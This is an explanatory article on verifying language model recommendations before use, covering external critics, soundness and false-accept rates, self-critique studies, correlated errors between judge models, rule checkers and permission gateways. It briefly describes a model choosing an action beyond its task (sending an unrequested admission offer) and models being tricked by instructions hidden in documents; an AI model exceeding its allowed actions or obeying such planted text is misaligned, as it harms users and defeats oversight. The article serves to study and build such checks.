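# Checking Language Model Recommendations with Search, Rules and Formal Verification

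## What it means to check a recommendation before using it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to requests with text. People ask these programs to recommend treatments, answer legal questions, make plans and write code, and companies let them send messages or move money. Their replies tend to read well even when they are wrong. Checking a recommendation means using a separate procedure to compare it with an explicit requirement, and acting on it only after it passes.

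The timing of a check affects whether it can prevent harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language models that plan and act. The check comes before any step of the plan runs in 15 of them, while the plan is running in eight, and afterwards in six. A check afterwards can help with auditing but can no longer prevent harm. A check before execution can stop an entire bad plan if the whole plan exists by then.

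In an invented example, a doctor asks a language model for a patient's daily dose of a drug, and the model recommends 1,000 mg. The patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 25, which is low. The drug's label, its official prescribing document, allows at most 400 mg a day when eGFR is below 30. The recommended dose is two and a half times that limit, which no one could tell from the recommendation alone.

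The patient is made up, but the mistake is common. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice from language models for patients with kidney impairment. Human prescribers make the same mistake. *Assessment of Drug Dosing Appropriateness in Hospitalized Chronic Kidney Disease Patients*, a study of hospital patients in the Al-Baha region of Saudi Arabia, found that 17% of medications had no dose adjustment although the patient's kidney function required one. According to *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, overdosing is a frequent cause of adverse drug reactions, and impaired kidney function is often the reason for it.

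### The propose-and-test loop

The *proposer* is the language model that suggests the answer. In the drug case, it is the model that wrote "1,000 mg a day". The *verifier* is the procedure that accepts the suggestion, rejects it, or reports that it cannot decide. It could be a few lines of code that fetch the patient's eGFR from the laboratory record and compare the dose with a limit. A verifier needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what a recommendation must satisfy, such as "if eGFR is below 30, the daily dose is at most 400 mg." "Prescribe safely" is too vague to be a specification, because two careful people could apply it to the same dose and disagree.

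The proposer receives the case and returns a recommendation, which the verifier tests. If the recommendation passes, it goes to the doctor or to the software that will carry it out. If it fails, the verifier sends it back with the reason ("1,000 mg exceeds the limit of 400 mg for eGFR below 30"), and the proposer tries again with that reason in the request. If the verifier cannot decide, perhaps because nobody has measured the patient's kidney function recently, the case goes to a person. This is called *deferral*.

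Automated planning has a well-known version of this arrangement, described in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), in which the language model guesses candidate plans and external critics check them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules, and calls the version for actions "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". In its sample program, a model has to tell an applicant named Nora which documents a master's programme requires. The task permits only looking up the requirements and answering Nora, but the model can also choose to send her an admission offer. If the model picks that action, a rule refuses it as "action not granted for this task", and the program includes the refusal in its next request to the model. The program gives up after four steps.

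Handschuh and colleagues also list the ways a reply can fail, from a broken format to a forbidden action. The last is a plausible but wrong answer, which nobody can detect from the reply alone. For example, a recommendation for 300 mg of the wrong drug would pass a test of the dose limit.

### What a verifier can promise

A *sound* verifier never accepts a recommendation that violates the specification. For a patient with an eGFR of 25, it rejects any dose above 400 mg, whatever the proposer writes. A *complete* verifier never rejects a recommendation that satisfies the specification, so it accepts 350 mg for the same patient even if the model wrote the dose as 0.35 g. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

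A verifier can stay sound by returning "unknown" when it cannot decide whether a claim is true or false. *Quokka* (2025), a method in which language models help to prove programs correct, relies on a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. The method requires every true or false verdict to be correct, but it does not assume that the verifier can always decide, since it may run out of time. The yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks also scores an "unknown" above a wrong verdict. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict.

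Usage of these words varies. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes tests that look for errors in a mathematical model, and calls them sound because they never raise a false alarm, which is completeness in the terms above. In both usages, a procedure is sound if the verdict it is designed to give is always correct when given. For a test that looks for errors, that verdict is "this is wrong".

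Most verifiers are neither sound nor complete, and for these people measure rates. The *false-accept rate* is the share of bad recommendations that the verifier accepts: if it passes 5 of 100 overdoses, the rate is 5%. The *true-accept rate* is the share of good recommendations that it accepts: if it passes 90 of 100 correct doses, the rate is 90%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, write them as conditional expectations. Let V(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to problem x and 0 if it rejects it. Then

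false-accept rate = E[V(x, y) | y is incorrect]

true-accept rate = E[V(x, y) | y is correct]

A verifier can be good at rejecting wrong answers but bad at accepting right ones, or the reverse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements from mathematics problems. One language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised scoring model, tested on a different set with artificially corrupted answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right depends on both rates and on how often the proposer is right.

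A sound verifier has a false-accept rate of zero across all recommendations the proposer could write. A measured rate of zero does not show that a verifier is sound, because the measurement covers only the recommendations in the test set, and after several rejections a proposer may start to produce answers unlike any of those.

A good verifier does not make up for a poor proposer either. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the soundness of the whole loop comes from its critics, but its completeness depends on whether the language model ever generates a suitable candidate. If the model never suggests 400 mg or less, the loop rejects its suggestions forever. *Grading the Graders* (2026) adds that the most common verifiers can confirm a proposed candidate but cannot prove that no candidate was missed. A dose within the label's limit may still be a worse choice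 than a different drug that the model never mentioned.

### Checking an answer and verifying a network

A passed check covers one answer. The next answer needs its own check, and the network that produced both remains as unexamined as before.

Verifying a neural network is a much larger job, because it means proving a property for a whole set of inputs. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Ladner and colleagues call this an open problem. The largest network among the competition's scored benchmarks, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify, and the team that contributed image-processing transformers cut them down to two or three layers. The language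 models that Lu and colleagues tested have between about half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Current methods are far from being able to prove that such a model's recommendations will comply with the label for every possible patient.

Checking the answer avoids this problem, and computer scientists worked out the idea long before language models. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes the program checkers that Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed. After each run of a program, a checker either certifies that the program was correct on that input or declares it buggy. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) studies programs that make checking easy by supplying evidence, called a witness, with each output.

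Their introductory example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose an untrusted program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21, and adds the witness −2 and 5. The checker needs only three small calculations to confirm that 21 divides 252, that 21 divides 105, and that (−2 × 252) + (5 × 105) = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides the sum on the left, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The check works however the program found 21, even if it guessed.

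Alkassar and colleagues call the result "formal instance correctness", a proof about one output on one input. A checker can be much shorter than the algorithm whose output it checks. For one of the harder algorithms in the software library they studied, the description and code fill 15 pages, and the checker fits on one. But when they set out to prove that checker correct, they found a mistake. The algorithm pairs up points in a network along existing links, and the checker never tested whether the links in the answer existed.

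*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a guarantee can cover an AI system's output alone, even if nobody can interpret the system. Checking a language model's recommendations is practical only because of this. It works best where verifying a solution takes far less computation than finding one, as *Automation and Validation* puts it. Comparing a dose with a limit is such a problem, but deciding whether a drug is the best one for a patient is not, because no short piece of evidence would settle it.

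### When a recommendation is high-stakes

Checking a recommendation takes time and money, which the risk of a bad film suggestion hardly justifies. A recommendation is high-stakes to the degree that the harm it could cause is hard to reverse, an error does far more damage than a delay, and feedback comes late or never.

Dantas and colleagues give examples of actions that nobody can take back, among them a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment and a collision. The European Union's AI Act counts reversibility among the factors for deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, and under Article 7.2(i) outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy to reverse. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the obligations that come with the high-risk label.)

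Simple arithmetic can weigh the risk of error against delay. Handschuh and colleagues use the example of a payment desk, where holding a legitimate payment delays it by a day and releasing a fraudulent one loses the full amount. One of their sample payments is for 8,400. If a day's delay costs 50 in the same currency, holding the payment is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 50/8,400, or about 0.6%. The calculation favors acting quickly when delay itself does harm. Their counterexample is an emergency call, which no cautious default should hold back. A patient who needs a drug within the hour is in a similar position.

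Feedback matters because correcting errors afterwards is the main alternative to checking beforehand. An online shop can see within days that its suggestions are not selling, retrain its model and lose little. The doctor in the drug example may never learn of the harm, because it can appear weeks after the patient goes home, and another clinic may attribute it to age or to the kidney disease. A system can repeat such an error many times before anyone connects the cases.

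### Outputs and outcomes

Four checks could stand between the 1,000 mg recommendation and the patient, and each asks a different question:

- Written rules: does the dose break a limit that applies to this patient?
- Retrieved sources: do passages in the label or a trusted guideline support the dose?
- Formal verification: can a computer prove that the dose complies with the stated requirements?
- Look-ahead search: what would happen to the patient on this dose, and on the alternatives?

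The question about the patient's future differs from the questions about limits and passages because answering it requires a prediction. Let x be the input, here the patient's record and the doctor's request, and y the output, the recommended dose. The label's limit is a condition on x and y alone, so anyone who has the record and the recommendation can test it. "The drug never reaches a toxic level in the blood" is a condition on the outcome, which is what happens after the patient takes y. To test it before the patient takes the dose, the verifier needs a *model of outcomes*, an explicit description that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. One example is an equation that takes a dose and an eGFR and gives the drug's concentration in the blood over the next week.

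Dalrymple and colleagues write that without such a model, one can verify only relations between input and output, while many of the properties people care about are relations between input and outcome. Formal proof can be used for either kind of relation, since the statement to prove can concern the dose or its effects.

Experts set a label limit such as 400 mg by predicting outcomes for a whole class of patients, so the two relations are connected. The limit works as long as the patient resembles that class. A patient whose other medicines slow the removal of the drug could be harmed at 400 mg, even though the recommendation satisfies the rule. An outcome check could catch that case, but only if its model includes the other medicines. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software that was formally guaranteed to work, on assumptions such as two objects flying at precisely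 constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. The guarantee was about outcomes, but it covered only a kind of flight that real aircraft do not perform.

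## Why the check should come from outside the language model

The cheapest way to check the 1,000 mg recommendation is to ask the language model whether it is right. The best-known case against relying on its reply is *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

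- A language model's proposal comes with no guarantee of being correct.
- The model's critique of its own proposal comes with no guarantee either.
- Any guarantee therefore has to come from a sound verifier outside the model.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model's proposals need checking because of how the model works. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends about the same computation on each, however hard the question. They infer that it retrieves something close to text it learned from instead of working out the answer. The result may be right, but nothing in the process ensures it.

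For many problems, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. This makes critique look more promising than generation, but some researchers argue that it helps only a procedure that actually carries out the check. In their view, a model that retrieves plausible plans will also retrieve plausible criticisms, and there is no reason to expect those criticisms to be accurate unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

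The paper also makes the stronger claim that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves. The case for an outside check does not depend on this claim, because even a model that was right 95% of the time could not guarantee that any particular plan was correct.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a design called LLM-Modulo to supply the guarantee. The language model writes a candidate plan, and a bank of verifiers, which they call critics, tests it in a loop. The language model can also translate the plan into any format a critic needs, such as a timeline or a list of formal actions. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess matters such as style and may themselves be language models.

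If any hard critic finds an error, a controller combines the hard critics' feedback into one prompt for the next attempt. The feedback can be just "try again", or it can identify the first error, list all of them or suggest a fix.

For formal planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that validates plans. It starts from the initial state, checks that each action is possible in turn, updates the state after each one, and tests whether the plan reaches the goal. VAL needs a formal description of what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. An expert prepares this description once for each subject area, with drafts from the language model, and the user helps complete the statement of each new problem. Nobody coaches the model between rounds, partly because a person who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing.

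Programs called classical planners already find plans from such descriptions, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that these planners can use far less computation when they apply. The loop they propose is for problems that no planner can handle in full. Each critic may then check only one aspect of the plan and certify that it found no problems there.

As in any such loop, soundness depends on the critics and completeness depends on the model's guesses. The controller can widen the range of those guesses by varying the prompt.

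### What the early tests found

Most of the position paper's evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Only about 12% of the plans it produced for a suite of planning problems were executable and reached the goal. The most familiar of these problems is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems after seeing one worked example. Kambhampati's group then disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the structure of the problems. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600. The group took the drop as a sign that GPT-4 had been retrieving plans rather than constructing them.

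When VAL checked GPT-4's plans and gave feedback for up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on a delivery problem called Logistics. It reached only about 10% on the disguised version of Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rarely produced a plausible plan.

The main evidence on self-critique was a study of graph colouring, the task of giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small networks, and it coloured 16 correctly on the first attempt. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, the number fell to one. When an external program checked the answers instead, the number rose to nearly 40.

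The self-critique runs failed because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In 40 runs it produced a correct colouring at some point but never recognised it. In 39 of these it objected to clashes that did not exist and moved on to a wrong colouring. The other run counted as a success only because the rounds ran out just as the correct colouring appeared. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 30, but only five of those were correct, slightly fewer than 30 random picks would be expected to include.

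Results on other problems were mixed. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on an arithmetic puzzle from 5% to 3% but raised its score on Blocksworld from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 was a better verifier on Blocksworld, where it accepted about 85% of correct plans and 19% of incorrect ones. Using VAL as the verifier raised the Blocksworld score further, to 60% when VAL reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. On graph colouring, the content of the feedback made almost no difference. Taking 15 independent guesses and using a sound verifier to pick out a correct one worked as well as 15 rounds of detailed correction.

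### The loop on travel and scheduling tasks

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, by Atharva Gundawar and colleagues in the same group, tested the full loop on four tasks written in ordinary language. A format critic first checked that software could read the reply. Other critics then checked the plan against the task's requirements, and the loop ran for at most ten rounds. The table shows the share of cases solved by two leading models of 2024, first with a single prompt and then inside the loop.

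| Task | What the critics tested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries (180 cases) | The traveller's requirements and common-sense rules | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities (1,600) | Length of stays, available flights, being in the right city for events | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city (1,000) | Whether each meeting is possible at its time and place | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
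| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | Clashes with anyone's calendar | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop helped everywhere, but it left three quarters of the travel itineraries unsolved. On the 200 hardest trips, which had ten cities each, the number Claude solved correctly rose from 8 to 15.

Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan that the system returns as guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what the critics tested. The goal of the meeting task is to meet as many friends as possible, but its critic tested only whether each meeting could happen, so a plan to meet just one friend could pass. The critics also came from the benchmarks' own code, and a hospital or travel agency would not have such code. However, GPT-4 Turbo could write critics that worked equally well after small corrections, so producing them need not take much work.

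### What newer models can do

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model can spend more computation on harder questions, so there is less reason to think that it only retrieves answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested it on PlanBench, their standard collection of planning tests, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. It solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier model had reached 5% on the disguised problems. It still did badly on larger problems, solving about 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but worthless plan for 54.

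By 2026, some models could solve most of these test problems on their own. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97% of disguised Blocksworld problems. On the trip, meeting and calendar tasks that Gundawar and colleagues used, it scored 98%, 84% and 93%, well above GPT-4o's scores with critics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did far worse, solving 33% of disguised Blocksworld problems and 5% of trips. When it wrote only the formal description and a classical planner did the planning, it solved all the disguised Blocksworld problems but still only 3% of the trips. These figures call for some caution because each averages three runs of 50 problems, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a plan matched the reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues warn that such judges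 are brittle when both plans are in ordinary language.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks (PlanBench has at most five), and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per task, and GPT-5 solved 205. When they replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the new names, so memory may have helped with those, but on the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks in total. GPT-5 depended more on the names and solved 152 after the change.

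The claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true. The best ones produce long, valid plans without help, and disguising the names reduces the number of tasks the strongest model tested solves by a few percent instead of to nearly zero. But a language model's proposal still carries no guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks and the best classical planner failed on 126, but a classical planner that fails returns no plan, while a language model may return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard the invalid plans.

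The graph-colouring failure has also reappeared in models that reason at length. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models sometimes reach a valid plan partway through their reasoning, then overwrite it with an invalid one. Its remedy is to interrupt the model at turning points, such as the word "wait", and have it write out the plan so far for an external validator. If the plan passes, the model stops reasoning.

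### What self-checking can achieve

The strongest evidence against the pessimism about self-critique comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each problem 200 times and then checked its own answers, with no outside checker. For each check, it rewrote the answer as a formal-looking proof and searched it for errors. It checked each answer up to 50 times, and the answer with the best average score was selected. When the top answers were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs, looking for where they diverged.

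On 15 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model solved one with a single attempt, four when the most common of 200 answers was chosen, and eight with scrutiny. On 140 reasoning puzzles, it solved 63, 75 and 97 respectively. For one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong number and only one was correct. Under scrutiny, the correct answer scored 98% and the most common one 36%, so the model could identify a correct answer that it almost never produced.

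This shows that a model's critique of its own work can be useful. The result differs from that of the graph-colouring study partly because the method was different, since simply asking the model for a verdict still worked badly. On hard cases that Zhao and colleagues collected, GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong answers and o1-preview identified 69%.

The argument for an outside verifier still holds because a language model's checks are not guaranteed to be correct. Even with the best instructions, Gemini accepted 17% of incorrect solutions to a set of difficult mathematics problems and rejected 14% of correct ones. For 11 of the 15 AIME problems, at least one of the 200 answers was correct, so choosing answers with a perfect verifier would have solved 11 problems instead of eight. Someone given the 15 chosen answers also could not be certain which eight were correct. The full procedure cost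 about $650 per question at the prices of the time, or about $200 with a shortcut.

The missing guarantee matters more when a sound verifier is available. For example, no amount of sampling will improve on a sound test of the dose limit. But no sound verifier exists for choosing the best drug for a patient, so a method that only lowers the error rate may be the best one available.

### Whether a second model is independent

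A verifier outside the proposer is not necessarily sound. A second language model that reviews the first one's dose is no more guaranteed to be correct than the first. It can still be useful if it makes different mistakes, but if both models learned the same outdated dosing table, the second will approve the 1,000 mg dose that the first proposed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if an error by one says nothing about an error by the other. Then

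share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does too, 5% get past both, so adding the less accurate model catches no more false claims.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, regardless of who made them. When a model was used to grade other models' answers, it marked wrong answers as right if it shared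 the mistake, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

The overlap was even greater on a set of legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

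Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The standard formula for correlated samples then gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings.

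How often models fail on the same questions also varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested on them.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to take the second model from a different family, meaning a separately developed line of models. Lu and colleagues had 21 models check one another's solutions and found that a verifier improved results most when it came from a different family than the model that wrote the solution, and least when a model checked its own work. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit when two models judged the same fixed claims that neither had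 written. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

The two results are compatible if most of the gain comes from not having a model check its own output. Choosing a verifier from a different model family is not enough, because the formula's first term depends only on how often each model errs. A less accurate model from another company can therefore be a worse verifier than a more accurate one from the same company.

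A validator such as VAL is more independent, because it checks the plan against a description of the actions and learned nothing from the text used to train the language model that proposed the plan. Its verdict is only as reliable as that description. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude from their guarantee anything that the formal model of the task leaves out. If a language model drafted the description and the expert missed a mistake in it, the plan and the check may share that mistake.

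## Checking against written rules

The simplest verifier outside the language model is a list of written rules and a program that applies them. The program cannot compare a paragraph of advice with a limit, so it first extracts typed facts, which are values in a fixed form such as a number with a unit. It then applies the rules to those facts and returns either an acceptance or the rule that failed. For the 1,000 mg recommendation it needs two facts and one rule:

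- Fact from the recommendation: the daily dose is 1,000 mg.
- Fact from the laboratory record: the patient's eGFR is 25.
- Rule from the label: if eGFR is below 30, the daily dose is at most 400 mg.

The program rejects the recommendation because 25 is below 30 and 1,000 is more than 400. It cites the rule and both values, which the doctor can look up. The same facts always produce the same result, however persuasive the model's justification for the dose is.

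### Wrong facts and missing rules

Facts are easy to extract from database fields, but when they are in letters and notes, a language model often has to extract them.

A program can compare typed facts exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps write damage reports on medical devices. If the source gives the identifier BF-1HTJ0 and the draft replaces the final zero with the letter O, the system flags the difference. It accepts 03.11.2024 in place of 2024-11-03 because both are the same date. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details. It detected 72% of invented free-text statements, for which it could only estimate similarity of meaning.

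A correct rule can give the wrong result if the model extracts the wrong fact. Suppose the record contains an eGFR of 52 from last year and one of 25 from this week, and the model reports 52. The program finds that 52 is not below 30, so it does not apply the cap and accepts the 1,000 mg. Handschuh and colleagues have the model copy out a supporting quotation for each value, and a program then tests whether the quotation occurs in the source. This catches invented values but not the 52, which is in the record. A better safeguard here is to extract the date as well and use only the latest result. Quotation checks can also reject correct values. With one small model that quoted badly, the strict rule rejected so many that accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

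If a patient's eGFR is missing, a carelessly written program may find no value below 30, treat the kidneys as healthy and accept the dose. In the rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use, a missing fact counts as unknown unless the programmer has declared the information complete, so the verifier can defer a case with an unknown fact to a person.

A rule checker can miss a danger even when every fact it has is correct, because its rules cover only the dangers their writers foresaw. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, give the example of a 59-year-old woman with breast cancer and tuberculosis. She takes abemaciclib for the cancer and rifampin for the tuberculosis, and her kidneys and liver are healthy. A verifier with only kidney and liver rules would accept both prescriptions. But rifampin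 speeds up the breakdown of abemaciclib, and the verifier would need a rule about the two drugs together to catch this problem.

### Limits, preconditions and permissions

The dose cap limits a value, so testing it requires a number from the recommendation and the facts that determine which limit applies.

Preconditions state what must be true before an action can happen. In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) built a precondition checker for household robots that follow a language model's plans. The checker is about 250 lines of Python and contains no language model. It tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and be holding nothing. It can put an object into a container only if the container is open.

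Like VAL, the checker tests the actions in order and updates its facts after each one. It stops at the first violation and returns a specific reason, such as that the robot tried to pick up an object before finding it. The language model then rewrites only the affected part of the plan.

In a simulator, the checker blocked 206 actions across four language models and 38 tasks. Bui and colleagues measured the benefit by the share of steps that the simulator accepted, a signal the checker never receives. This share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once. Gains for three planners that already worked in a more structured way ranged from 1.6 to 8.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The check took about 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

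An executable plan can still be wrong. On a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, the checker removed redundant steps but did not make the plans more correct. The planners still referred to objects that were not there.

Permissions determine who may do what, whether or not it is a good idea. Amazon Web Services developed the Cedar language for writing them. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) explains how Amazon applies Cedar to agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by specifying who is acting, the action, its target and any conditions. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request and blocks it unless at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which translate policy documents into logic, test what a model says instead of what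 it does.

For example, a hospital could permit its assistant to draft medication orders and forbid it to sign them. The gateway would also stop the assistant from deleting an order, because no policy permits that. If an administrator later permitted "all actions on orders", signing would still be blocked. The gateway is outside the model, so these rules hold even if someone tricks the model with instructions hidden in a document. They would stop the assistant from drafting an order for 1,000 mg only if the policy included a lower dose limit.

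Before the policies take effect, an automated analysis checks for any that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect. A person must still judge whether a policy expresses what the hospital intended.

### Where to put the rules

In the drug example, the model proposes a dose, and the program then applies the rules to accept or refuse it. Handschuh and colleagues also describe designs in which the rules come first. A program could look up the patient's eGFR, work out that the cap is 400 mg, and ask the model to choose a dose up to that amount. In a third design, the model only extracts information. It might find the eGFR in a referral letter, and the program would use that value to work out the permitted dose.

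No measurement in the catalogue isolates the effect of applying rules after the model. The nearest evidence is a hackathon project that paid an invoice only if it passed both the model's review and a set of coded checks. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 178, the coded checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held back seven of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with two for the model alone. In an earlier blind test, before the developers added some of the checks, the combination wrongly paid 29 of 600 invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests.

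There is better evidence for putting the rules first. In simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, a program used the rules to choose each question, and language models phrased it and judged the answer. All 770 interviews ended in the correct decision. A model that applied the same rules from its instructions did about as well in interviews of up to 48 questions, but was right in only 39 of 60 interviews with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors in these longer interviews, 45 were unsafe.

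Using the model only to extract facts helped most with questions about many documents at once. For a collection of 100 agreements, a model alone at a low-effort setting never produced an exact, complete list in six attempts. Having the model extract the facts and then using rules to compile the lists gave correct answers to all ten test questions. The extraction cost 43.6 cents, about as much as asking the model alone 36 questions.

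For a short task with few rules, the combined system may not be worth using. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much.

### Rule checks on medication orders

Hospitals were using rules to check prescribers' orders long before language models existed, so medicine has the longest record of how such checks perform. Zhu and colleagues compared a Chinese hospital's rule system, which doctors and pharmacists had maintained by hand for over 20 years, with a senior pharmacist working from memory and with their own hybrid system. In the hybrid, a language model lists the checks a prescription needs, a program retrieves the relevant entries from a drug database, and a language model writes the verdict.

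The test covered 100 real inpatient cases, each checked for five kinds of problem. Of the resulting 500 points to check, 37 had a problem. The counts and rates below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Checker | Problems found | False alarms | False-accept rate | True-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 | 54% | 100% |
| Hospital's rules | 25 of 37 | 23 | 32% | 95% |
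| Hybrid | 26 of 37 | 9 | 30% | 98% |

The hybrid found only one more problem than the old rules, and its main advantage was fewer false alarms. The comparison also favours the hybrid, because the correct answers came from the same pharmacist working with the hybrid's own database. The rule system missed every problem that involved a special population, such as patients with poor kidney function, because that information was usually in notes and reports that the system could not process. The hybrid found most of these problems but raised some false alarms of its own, for instance about salt solution used to flush a drip, because the package insert does not list flushing as a medical use.

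Even good rules also have to be switched on to catch unsafe orders. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial rule base with fictitious patients and unsafe orders. With every alert enabled, it scored 94%. Across 358 hospitals that used the same product, the average score was between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and individual hospitals' scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation, so Co and colleagues attribute the gap to how each hospital configured the rules. These scores exclude orders that are dangerous because of a laboratory result, since the test of the full product could not cover them.

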